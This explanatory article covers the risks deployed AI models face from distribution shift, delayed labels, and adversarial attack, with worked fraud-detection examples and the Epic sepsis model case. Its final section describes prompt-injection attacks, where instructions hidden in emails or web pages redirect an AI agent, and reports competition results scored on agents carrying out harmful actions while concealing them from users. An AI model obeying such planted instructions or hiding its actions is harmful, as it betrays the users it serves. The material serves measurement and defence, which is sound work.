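# Environmental exposure of AI models in operation: adversarial pressure, operational uncertainty and performance volatility

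## What environmental exposure means

Environmental exposure is the part of a deployed AI model's risk that comes from where and how it runs: the conditions around it, people trying to make it fail, and changes in its error rate over time. The term has no standard definition. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) use it more narrowly in *CORTEX*, a framework for scoring AI risk, to mean a system's public reach and the sensitivity of its setting. The term does not refer to AI's carbon footprint or to the "exposure" of jobs to automation that labour economists estimate.

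In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a bank trains a model to flag fraudulent card payments and tests it on a month of payments held out of training. The model catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly blocks one honest payment in 200, so the bank starts using it. During the next year, the bank takes over a smaller lender whose customers are mostly students, who buy different things at different hours. A fraud ring works out that the model rarely flags small donations to charities and starts running stolen cards through them. The bank's payment processor releases an update that records the time of purchase in a different format. The bank has not changed the model, but its catch rate falls to 60%, recovers a little and falls again.

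The students and the new time format are part of the model's *operational uncertainty*, which is how far and how unpredictably live conditions differ from those in which the bank tested it. The fraud ring supplies *adversarial pressure*, which is the number, skill and persistence of deliberate attempts to make the model fail over a stated period. Adversarial pressure describes the attackers, whereas *susceptibility* is how likely the model is to fail when somebody tries a given attack. A model can be highly susceptible for years without anyone attacking it. The slide in the catch rate is *performance volatility*, meaning real movement of the error rate beyond what sampling noise explains. With 1,000 frauds in a month, chance alone typically moves the catch rate by about one percentage point, so it could explain a dip to 89% but not a fall to 60%.

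These parts overlap because volatility is largely an effect of the other two, so an analyst who adds up a separate charge for each will count some of the same losses twice. Volatility still needs its own name because a bank can often detect a change in its error rate long before it can explain the change.

Grouping bad weather with deliberate attacks has precedent. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies report for the US Department of the Air Force, defines "AI corruption" to include both deliberate and unintentional causes. Its examples range from a server break-in to heavy rain or fog that distorts sensor readings.

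### Risk as expected harm

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written at the US Defense Department and two research organisations that work with it, define risk as a combination of how severe a mishap is and how probable it is. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them for each possible outcome and add up the results:

R(m, s) = Σ P(o | m, s) × L(o, s)

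Here m is the model, s is the setting in which it runs, and o is an outcome such as a missed fraud. P is the probability of that outcome, or the expected number of times it occurs over a period, and L is the loss it causes. The sum is the expected harm. It is the same for one loss of a million dollars as for a million losses of one dollar, which works well enough for card fraud but poorly for rare disasters.

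The setting appears in both factors, and arithmetic on the invented bank shows how much that matters. Suppose the bank handles a million payments a month, a missed fraud costs $200 on average, and wrongly blocking an honest payment costs $5 in phone calls and annoyance.

| Conditions | Frauds per month | Frauds missed | Honest payments blocked | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 1,000 | 100 | 4,995 | $44,975 |
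| Fraud three times as common | 3,000 | 300 | 4,985 | $84,925 |
| The same, and the catch rate falls to 60% | 3,000 | 1,200 | 4,985 | $264,925 |

From the first row to the second, the model catches the same share of frauds and blocks the same share of honest payments, but the expected loss nearly doubles. The loss per outcome can also change. In a bank where the average missed fraud costs $2,000, the same model under the tested conditions would have an expected loss of about $225,000 a month. So a claim like "this model is low-risk" is incomplete unless it specifies a setting. Kapusta and colleagues likewise define assurance as covering a system only "while operating within its defined scope". Engineers often call that scope the *operating domain*, the written set of conditions in which they intend the system to work.

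### How live data come to differ from test data

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it receives in use. Statisticians describe it using X for the inputs (amount, merchant, hour) and Y for the correct answer (fraud or honest). *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) follows an established division of shift into three kinds.

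P(X), the distribution of inputs, changes when, for example, the bank starts processing many more late-night payments for takeaway food, even though a given payment is no more likely to be fraudulent than before. The effect on accuracy depends on how well the model learned to score such payments. If the training data contained almost none, its scores for them are unreliable. The National Academies give the example of a model trained without data from below-freezing weather, which will not be accurate in the cold.

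When class frequencies change, P(Y) changes. In the table's example, fraud becomes three times as common, while fraudulent and honest payments each look the same as before.

*Concept drift* is a change over time in the relation between inputs X and correct answers Y, written P(Y | X). For example, a small donation to a charity may be almost certainly honest before a fraud ring starts making such donations, but often fraudulent afterward. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes drift in the fraudulent class as adversarial because the people producing the data have a reason to change it.

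The processor's update does not fit neatly into any of these because it changes both the inputs and the relation. The National Academies warn that even an update to a sensor's software can shift the data, and a new time format has the same effect. It changes the recorded values, and "23" in that field may no longer mean eleven at night.

In practice, these kinds of change are harder to separate than the notation suggests. Suppose a payment has a 50% chance of being fraudulent when one payment in 1,000 is a fraud. If fraud triples and nothing else changes, Bayes' rule raises that chance to about 75%. The relation between input and answer has changed, even though fraudsters are using the same methods. By convention, this counts as a change in class frequencies as long as the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

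The distinction matters because some common measures of quality, among which Prati and de Faria list accuracy and precision, can change when only the class frequencies change. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and in the table it rises from 15% to 35% when fraud triples. A manager watching precision would see a marked improvement in a month when expected losses nearly doubled.

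Studies also use these terms differently, so a reader comparing them has to check the definitions. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) uses "concept drift" for any sufficiently large change in inputs and answers taken together, which covers all the cases above.

### Late and missing answers

A bank can count its model's errors only once it knows the right answers. *Label delay* is the time between a model's output and the confirmation of whether it was correct. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports this delay for a real fraud-detection system. Only 1% of fraudulent cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. More than 90% of the accounts had another transaction within a day of the first fraud. The model therefore usually has to score the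 next payment on a stolen card before anyone has confirmed the theft.

Other ways of getting the answer are slower. Prati and de Faria say that confirmation through a chargeback (the reversal of a payment that the cardholder disputes) takes weeks. Card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks, which limits the wait.

Some of a model's predictions are never checked against the true outcome, or are checked against a wrong record of it. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that a bank's few investigators can check only a fraction of the alerts, and that some customers rarely look at their statements. The model's own decisions can also prevent outcomes from being known. Prati and de Faria describe this for lending and medical screening, where the outcome becomes known only for the people whom the model accepted. Fraud detection has a similar problem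 because a blocked payment cannot produce a chargeback. Unless the customer complains, the bank may never learn whether the payment was legitimate. An error rate computed only from the known outcomes can be biased, and more data of the same kind will not correct the bias.

Concept drift is the kind of shift that is hardest to detect while labels are delayed. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* explains that, until the labels arrive, it can be detected only if the inputs change too. If the ring's donations are few enough and look like everybody else's, the incoming data shows no change. Banks could in principle monitor the inputs anyway, but *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) found that work on card fraud mostly diagnosed drift passively, after the error rate had gone up, and measuring the error rate requires labels. For this hidden drift,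 detection delay, the time between the start of a harmful change and the alarm, is therefore at least as long as the label delay. In the invented bank, the fall in the catch rate costs an extra $180,000 a month, so a ten-day wait for labels costs about $60,000 before anyone could have known.

### Inherent and residual risk

The losses in the table assume that nobody acts on the frauds the model misses. They show the *inherent risk*, which is the expected harm before safeguards are counted. *Residual risk* is the expected harm that remains after counting safeguards, including monitoring. If the bank's investigators recover half the money from missed frauds in the worst month, the expected loss falls from $264,925 to $144,925, excluding the cost of the investigators.

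The word "inherent" can mislead because it suggests a property of the model, when inherent risk depends on the setting as much as any other R does. It also depends on what the assessor counts as a safeguard. For example, many online shops ask for a one-time code before they accept a card. If one assessor treats the code as part of the setting and another treats it as a protection that the bank has added, they will report different inherent risks for the same system. Their residual risks should agree, since both take the code into account, so residual risk is the better basis for deciding whether to deploy. The inherent figure is still useful for showing how much depends on the safeguards continuing to work.

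Nobody can eliminate residual risk, so Kapusta and colleagues ask whether the known residual risks, together with those that come from understanding the system imperfectly, stay within what the organisation will tolerate.

### Older uses of "exposure"

Disaster researchers commonly break risk down into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For a flood, the hazard is the water, the exposure is the people and buildings on the flood plain, and the vulnerability is how badly the water would harm them. If the flood plain is empty, there is still a hazard but no risk. The term "environmental exposure", as applied to AI models, does not fit this scheme neatly. Susceptibility matches vulnerability well enough, but adversarial pressure is closer to a hazard than to an exposure, and the closest equivalent to exposure is the volume and value of the payments that pass through the model.

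The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software security flaws from 0 to 10, is a closer parallel. *A Complete Guide to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 2.0* (Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky, 2007) describes a group of "Environmental" metrics for whatever is unique to one user's environment. Version 4.0, specified in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), keeps the group. Base metrics describe the flaw itself and stay the same everywhere. The organisation running the software sets the Environmental metrics according to its own protections and how much it depends on the system. For example, if a flaw can be attacked from the internet but the affected machine is on an isolated network, the organisation can lower the rating for how remotely an attacker can reach it. If the organisation enters nothing, the calculation uses the worst case for how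 much the system matters.

Like R(m, s), this gives one flaw a different score at each site. The US National Vulnerability Database rates the Base metrics and leaves the Environmental ones to each organisation, according to its *Vulnerability Metrics*. A CVSS score ranks severity and does not estimate expected loss. FIRST places monetary losses and the number of customers affected outside the scope of CVSS.

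Car makers use the word in yet another way. Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability. The consultancy Kugler Maag explains exposure as how frequently an operational situation arises, on a scale from E0 to E4. In its example of headlights that fail on a winding country road at night, exposure is how often people drive such roads in the dark, not how often the headlights fail. According to the software vendor itemis, engineers use the three ratings to determine how strict the safety requirements must be, from ordinary quality management up to ASIL D, the most demanding level.

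The car-safety sense of exposure is useful for AI models because it requires an estimate of how often each condition occurs, which test reports seldom include. The standard itself applies less well, because ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) covers only hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems and excludes their nominal performance. A camera model that runs exactly as its engineers built it but misreads a foggy road has not malfunctioned on that wording.

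## Measuring how far live conditions depart from tested ones

Measurement starts with the written operating domain, the conditions the model is meant to handle, because a foggy road counts against a camera model only if its engineers meant it to work in fog. An analyst then estimates the share of live cases outside that domain, measures the distance between the test data and the live data, and works out how that distance affects the error rate. Of these quantities, only the error rate is used to calculate harm, and it is the hardest to obtain when the correct answers are late or missing.

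### Writing down the operating domain

The idea comes from automated driving, where engineers call it the "operational design domain" (ODD). The car industry's definition, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes, covers environment, geography, time of day and the features a road must or must not have. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has adapted it for AI components.

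A domain is most useful when somebody can check its limits. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which deals with railways, gives an example in which experts limited the brightness of photographs of a part and allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and to sit up to 5 millimetres out of place. A simple program can measure brightness, rotation and position, and reject any photograph that breaks a limit.

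Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. They can write down the speeds and weather in which an aircraft may land, but the model that looks for the runway receives pixels, and "light rain" is hard to translate into limits on pixel values. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) instead derives the operational domain from recorded data, so the domain may omit conditions that were never recorded.

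Once the domain exists, engineers can check whether their tests cover it. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, divide each condition into ranges, list every combination of ranges, and strike out the combinations that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety. Coverage is then

r = (remaining combinations with at least one test case) / (all remaining combinations)

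and they require r = 1. Their case study is VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. It uses 100 ranges of relative altitude, 32 ranges of vertical speed for each aircraft and 60 ranges of time until the aircraft are closest. That makes about 6.1 million combinations before any are struck out, while the database of test scenarios has 1.97 million rows. Stefani and colleagues report that their method shrinks the space by roughly 60% without discarding any combination that matters for safety.

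Even full coverage is weak evidence that a model works. A single test case is enough to cover a combination, and Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct behaviour for that combination. The measure also gives the same weight to a combination that occurs every hour as to one that occurs once in ten years. That suits a certifier looking for gaps, but estimating expected harm also requires knowing how often each combination occurs.

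For AI agents, which take actions through software, the written description of the test environment can be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports tests in which the prompts described a simulation without internet access, although the machines were connected to the internet.

### Counting the cases outside

Suppose the bank from the previous section also uses a model to read identity documents that new applicants photograph. The model's operating domain covers passports and driving licences from twelve countries, in photographs above a certain sharpness. The bank draws 2,000 live applications at random and finds 60 with other documents, such as residence permits. The estimated share outside the domain is 3%, plus or minus about 0.75 percentage points of sampling error. If the bank had found none, the true share could still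 plausibly be as high as 0.15%.

Writing q for this share, the overall error rate is

E = (1 − q) × E(inside) + q × E(outside)

If the model misreads 3.6% of the documents inside its domain, the first term is about 3.5%. Nobody has tested the model on residence permits, so its error rate on them could be anything from zero to 100%, which puts the overall rate between 3.5% and 6.5%. The bank can narrow that range by testing the model on some permits, or remove the second term by sending all of them to staff.

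A case inside the domain, such as a passport with a new design from one of the twelve countries, may still be unlike anything in the training data. Engineers call such inputs *out-of-distribution*. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) therefore treats staying within the domain and staying within the distribution as separate requirements. Dario and colleagues add another category, "out-of-model-scope", for inputs on which a particular model performs unacceptably, even if they resemble the training data. This category could include an old passport that the model misreads and exclude the new one if the model reads it well.

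Out-of-distribution detectors score how unusual each input is. Some use the model's confidence, some measure the input's distance from the nearest training examples, and others use a second network trained to compress and rebuild familiar images, treating a poor reconstruction as a warning. The analyst then picks a threshold. The share of inputs beyond it can differ from the share that is unfamiliar, because the detector flags some familiar inputs and misses some unfamiliar ones. Suppose a bank sets the threshold so that 5% of familiar documents trigger the detector, and 8% of live documents do. If the detector catches 80% of unfamiliar documents, then the true unfamiliar share u satisfies 0.05(1 − u) + 0.8u = 0.08, which gives u = 4%. The 80% is doubtful because the bank measured it on the unfamiliar documents it had for testing, and those in live use may be easier or harder to detect.

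These scores are also imperfect guides to error. *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) examined four multi-module systems, for driving, object tracking, speech recognition and dialogue, in more than 700 experimental configurations. Corrupted inputs changed the modules' scores, but only some modules' scores correlated strongly with errors in the system's final output. Simple rules for rejecting suspicious inputs still improved performance on corrupted data by up to 38%. A detector can therefore be a useful filter even when the bank should not read its alarm rate as an error rate.

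### Measuring distance

Familiar cases can also arrive in new proportions. The *population stability index* (PSI), a long-standing tool in credit scoring, compares the proportions in two sets of data. The analyst divides a variable into bins and computes

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of test cases in bin i, qᵢ is the share of live cases in it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The two factors always have the same sign, so an increase in one bin cannot cancel a decrease in another.

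Suppose 80% of the documents in the bank's test came from salaried applicants and 20% from students, and the split after the takeover is 60/40. The salaried group adds (0.6 − 0.8) × ln(0.6/0.8), or about 0.058, to the PSI, and the students add (0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.139. The total is about 0.196. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major change, so this change is moderate.

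The rule of thumb uses the same thresholds for every sample size. Even when nothing has changed, two random samples differ by chance, and the expected PSI is roughly (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m), where B is the number of bins and n and m are the sample sizes. With ten bins and 200 documents in each sample, the expected PSI is 0.09, just below the first threshold.

Empty bins cause a different problem: if the test contained no students, the formula would divide by zero. Analysts usually replace the zero with a small share, but the result depends on which one they pick. A bin that grows from nothing to 1% of cases adds about 0.046 to the index if the analyst substitutes 0.01%, and about 0.092 with 0.0001%.

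PSI also misses changes in how variables combine, because analysts usually compute it for one variable at a time. For example, a test set might contain equal numbers of passports and licences, with half the photographs of each dark. If every passport photograph is later dark and every licence photograph bright, each variable still splits 50/50 and both indices are zero, even though bright passports and dark licences, which made up half the test cases, have disappeared.

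A classifier can detect this. The analyst mixes equal numbers of test and live cases, labels each by its origin, trains a classifier on part of the mixture to predict the origin, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two sets have the same distribution, no classifier can do better than 50% except by luck. Otherwise the best achievable accuracy is

½ + ½ × TV, where TV = ½ × Σ |qᵢ − pᵢ|

TV is the *total variation distance*, the share of cases that would have to move between bins to turn one distribution into the other. For the passports and licences, TV is 0.5 and the best accuracy is 75%. For the change from 80/20 to 60/40, TV is 0.2 and the best accuracy is 60%. The classifier reaches that accuracy by guessing "live" for every student.

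The method fails in two opposite ways. If the data include the upload date, the classifier will separate the test and live sets almost perfectly but show only that the live cases are newer. A classifier that is weak or has too little training data may stay at 50% accuracy even when the sets differ. An accuracy of 50% therefore shows only that this classifier found no difference.

### From distance to error

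Whether a PSI of 0.196 matters depends on how well the model reads each group's documents. The table shows three possible cases with the same change in customers, and so the same PSI.

| Error rate, salaried | Error rate, students | Overall error at 80/20 | Overall error at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 3.6% | 5.2% |
| 5% | 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 2% | 8.4% | 6.8% |

The distance between live and tested conditions therefore does not measure harm. As long as the error rate within each group stays the same, the change in overall error is Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × eᵢ, where eᵢ is the error rate in group i. With two groups, this is the shift in shares multiplied by the gap between the error rates, which in the first row is 0.2 × 8 points = 1.6 points. A bank that knows its error rate for each group can calculate this change without live labels.

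*Importance weighting* extends the sum to inputs that do not fall into a few groups. The analyst weights each labelled test case by how common such inputs are in live use divided by how common they were in the test, and computes the weighted error. Here each salaried applicant gets a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and each student gets 0.4/0.2 = 2, which again produces 5.2%. With more complicated inputs, the classifier that separates test from live data can supply the weights. A document that it gives a 75% chance of being live gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3.

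Large weights make the estimate less certain. With the weights above, 1,000 test cases carry about as much information as 800 unweighted ones. If students had made up only 1% of the test, a handful of their documents would largely determine the estimate. Weighting cannot correct for a group that is absent from the test. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods of this kind also assume that no concept drift has occurred. It adds that most research has assumed a single known source of change, although in practice the population can change while data quality deteriorates.

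### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

Another family of methods uses the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers. If a model is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, and the same holds at every other level, then its average confidence on unlabelled data estimates its accuracy there. Modern neural networks are usually overconfident, so the analyst has to calibrate them first. A common technique divides the model's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. A larger T makes the model less confident, and the analyst chooses the T at which average confidence matches accuracy on labelled validation data.

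In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) argue that a single correction is not enough when some classes are much rarer than others. A model trained on such data tends to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, and one value of T can correct the average confidence while leaving it wrong for both groups. Their tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each class and averages the results of several confidence measures.

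They tested MOVAL on three image-classification tasks under 197 kinds of shift. Seven of these were real collections of skin images from institutions that had supplied none of the training data, and the rest were synthetic corruptions of everyday pictures. Compared with the best existing method, MOVAL reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 4.9 percentage points to 3.1. Its errors were much larger for sensitivity, the share of cases of a class that the model finds, where the average fell from 19.4 points to 15.8. A fraud model's catch rate is a sensitivity, and an estimate that is off by 16 points would hardly help a bank decide whether that rate has dropped from 90% to 80%.

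Accuracy estimates get worse when the mix of classes changes. When Li and colleagues built a test set from only the two rarest of ten classes, the average error in estimated accuracy was 27.0 points with the standard corrections and 21.7 with class-specific ones. That case is extreme, but it is worrying for fraud detection, where the rare class grows during an attack. The results also come from the tool's own developers, who used different combinations of methods for different tasks and metrics. A user would have to choose a combination without live labels.

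The results were better for medical scans. When the model outlined a prostate or a brain lesion on three-dimensional MRI scans, class-specific corrections lowered the average error in the estimated F1 score from 15.4 points to 4.7. The F1 score measures how well the model's outline overlaps the true one.

All these estimates rely on the model's own outputs. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that shift amplifies a model's biases, which weakens the link between its outputs and its real performance. It therefore adds a second, general-purpose model and estimates accuracy from how closely the original model agrees with a blend of the two. This should help when the second model makes different mistakes, but much less when both misread the same documents. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains an evaluator on many labelled datasets to learn how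 accuracy tends to change under different kinds of shift. *Suitability Filter* (2025) aims only to detect that performance has fallen, not to estimate by how much.

### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal every drift

Concept drift limits how accurately any method can estimate a model's error rate without labels. Suppose a fraud model had an error rate of 3.6% in testing. If nothing changed, the rate would stay at 3.6%. But if every fraudulent kind of payment became honest and every honest kind became fraudulent, while the payments themselves looked exactly the same, the rate would rise to 96.4%. A method without labels receives the same inputs and model outputs in both cases, so it has no basis for giving different estimates. Any single estimate will be wrong by at least 46.4 percentage points in one of them.

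The argument also holds for smaller, more realistic changes. If the right answer flips for 1% of payments, all of which the model used to classify correctly, its error rate rises by one percentage point while the unlabelled data stay the same.

To estimate error without labels, an analyst has to assume what kind of change has happened. Importance weighting assumes that the relation between inputs and answers stays fixed. Some other methods assume that only the class frequencies have changed and each class looks the same as before. Others assume that any harmful drift will also change the inputs. These assumptions are often reasonable, but unlabelled data alone cannot confirm them.

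A modest number of labels is enough to estimate a model's live error rate, whatever kind of drift has occurred. If a bank checks 400 randomly chosen outputs and finds errors in 5%, the true rate is probably within about two percentage points of that. The outputs have to be chosen at random. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) warns that the estimate is generally biased unless labels are missing completely at random.

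### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* expresses uncertainty about an individual answer by producing a set of answers designed to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For a smudged digit on a licence, the set might be {3, 8}.

In the simplest version, the analyst takes n labelled cases that the model did not train on and gives each a score, for instance one minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. To reach coverage of 1 − α, the analyst sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. With 999 cases and a target of 90%, this is the 900th smallest score. For each new input, the prediction set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

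The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α, even if the model is poor, though a poor model produces larger sets. The guarantee holds because the new case's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking among the 999 old ones, so it has at least a 900 in 1,000 chance of being no higher than the cut-off. This requires *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the old cases and the new one together would leave their joint probabilities unchanged. Independent cases from one unchanging population are exchangeable, but distribution shift generally breaks this condition.

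Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 95% of salaried applicants and 70% of students. With an 80/20 mix, coverage is exactly the promised 90%. With a 60/40 mix, it falls to 85%, and the analyst gets no warning. The guarantee applies only to the average, so coverage for students was only 70% even before the mix changed. Accurate importance weights can restore the average, but only if the relation between inputs and answers stays fixed.

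Coverage also does not measure accuracy. Li and colleagues describe conformal prediction and performance estimation as related but distinct goals. A model whose sets always contain all ten digits has perfect coverage but is useless. The bank can track the size of the sets without labels. If the sets grow, live documents are harder for the model to read, but a model that is confidently wrong will still produce small sets.

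### The Epic sepsis model

A case from American hospitals shows how hard it can be to explain why a model performs worse than its developer reported. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early, and in 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that scores patients' risk of it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it generated alerts for 18% of all patients.

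Epic's sepsis model achieved an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so a coin toss would achieve 0.5. A later paper, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, cites external results for the model's first version ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

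Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to differences in how Epic and the Michigan team defined and timed sepsis. He told the University of Michigan IHPI that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and removed scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Much of the gap may therefore come from a change in what counted as a right answer, which comparing the patients would not have revealed.

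In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital system trains or adjusts on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version beat the old one at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

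Performance still varied by site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. At these thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of cases.

The study also shows that a model's reported performance can leave out cases outside its domain. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who already had sepsis by then, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The 60% catch rate applies only to the remaining patients. Counting the excluded patients as missed gives a catch rate of about 42% at Michigan.

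Clinicians in that study saw the alerts, which may have influenced which patients they tested and treated, and so which ones the researchers counted as having sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this by hiding the scores from staff while they ran the second version of the model on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. They found no drift in performance between March and August 2024, but performance varied considerably by location. When predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, the model had an AUC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

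Dutta and colleagues then judged the same scores against three standard definitions of sepsis. For whole visits, the AUC was 0.85 under the definition the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance, 0.89 under the one the hospitals had trained the model on, and 0.94 under the one Medicare uses to assess hospital quality. The patients and scores were identical each time, so PSI, a classifier or any other comparison of inputs would have measured a distance of zero. A hospital that wants to compare its results with a developer's has to write down what counts as a right answer, along with the operating domain, before it measures anything else.

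## Measuring how often a model is attacked and how often attacks succeed

Fraudsters try to fool a bank's fraud-detection model, unlike patients assessed by a sepsis model. The harm they do depends on both adversarial pressure, measured as the number of attempts a day (λ), and the model's susceptibility, measured as the probability that each attempt works (p). The expected number of successes a day is λ × p. At 50 attempts a day and p = 0.1%, a fraud ring succeeds about once every 20 days.

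A laboratory's *attack success rate* estimates p, how often attacks succeed. It can't be used to estimate λ, how often the model is attacked, because the testers decide how many attacks to run. The estimate of p also applies to only one threat model, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe as a statement of what attackers want, what they know and can do, and what counts as success.

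Live records may not show how well a model resists attacks, because a bank that has found no successful attacks in a year may not have attracted any attackers.

### Repeated attempts

If attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that all N of them fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A defence that lowers the success rate per attempt to 0.01% reduces that chance to about 9.5%, but an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts still has about a 63% chance.

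Real attempts are rarely independent, and p is rarely the same for all of them. This matters in tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack got through the model's defences 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

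The formula overestimates the chance of success for repeated attempts on one target when some targets are much easier than others. Suppose that 10% of attempts succeed against 1% of targets and none succeed against the rest, so that p averages 0.1%. An attacker who tries one random target 1,000 times has about a 1% chance of success, while an attacker who tries 1,000 random targets once each has the 63% chance that the formula gives.

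Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect in Meta's Llama 2 chat models, using 100 harmful requests. Under most of the model settings they tried, a single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts varied far more, because some settings gave a small chance of success to many requests that previously had almost none. The average p therefore poorly predicted what a persistent attacker could achieve.

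The formula underestimates the chance of at least one success when attackers learn from failure. If an attacker starts at p = 0.1% and learns enough to double it every 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 99.8%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports hints of such learning in a public competition. Successes against several models began to come faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants were reusing strategies that had worked. Over the whole competition, though, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts.

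The formula also counts only the first success, but the harm usually continues after it. A ring with p = 0.1% expects one success in 1,000 attempts. If that success comes on the 500th attempt and the ring can repeat the same attack with a 50% success rate, the remaining 500 attempts produce about 250 more successes. It therefore helps to know how reliable each attack is. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each attack against the target many times to measure its success rate, on the grounds that attackers have limited time and resources.

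### What a success rate counts

Dziemian and colleagues recorded 271,588 attempts in their competition. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded, so the success rate is 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. Counting by scenario makes a larger difference. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%).

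The measured success rate also depends on how success is defined. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply to the user did not reveal it. That is reasonable in a study of hidden attacks, but a bank that wants to know how often an agent might send money to the wrong account would also need to count attacks that the reply revealed.

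Comparisons between attack methods can also mislead when the methods get different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack, which had 392 attempts at each request, and 31% for a rival that had one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. When they repeated a different study's unaltered requests 50 times each against a Llama 2 model, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best specialised attack in that study had scored 88%, although the two figures come from different judging systems.

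Those judging systems, which are often AI models themselves, add errors of their own. If the judge recognises a share TPR of true successes and wrongly accepts a share FPR of failures, the measured rate is on average

TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

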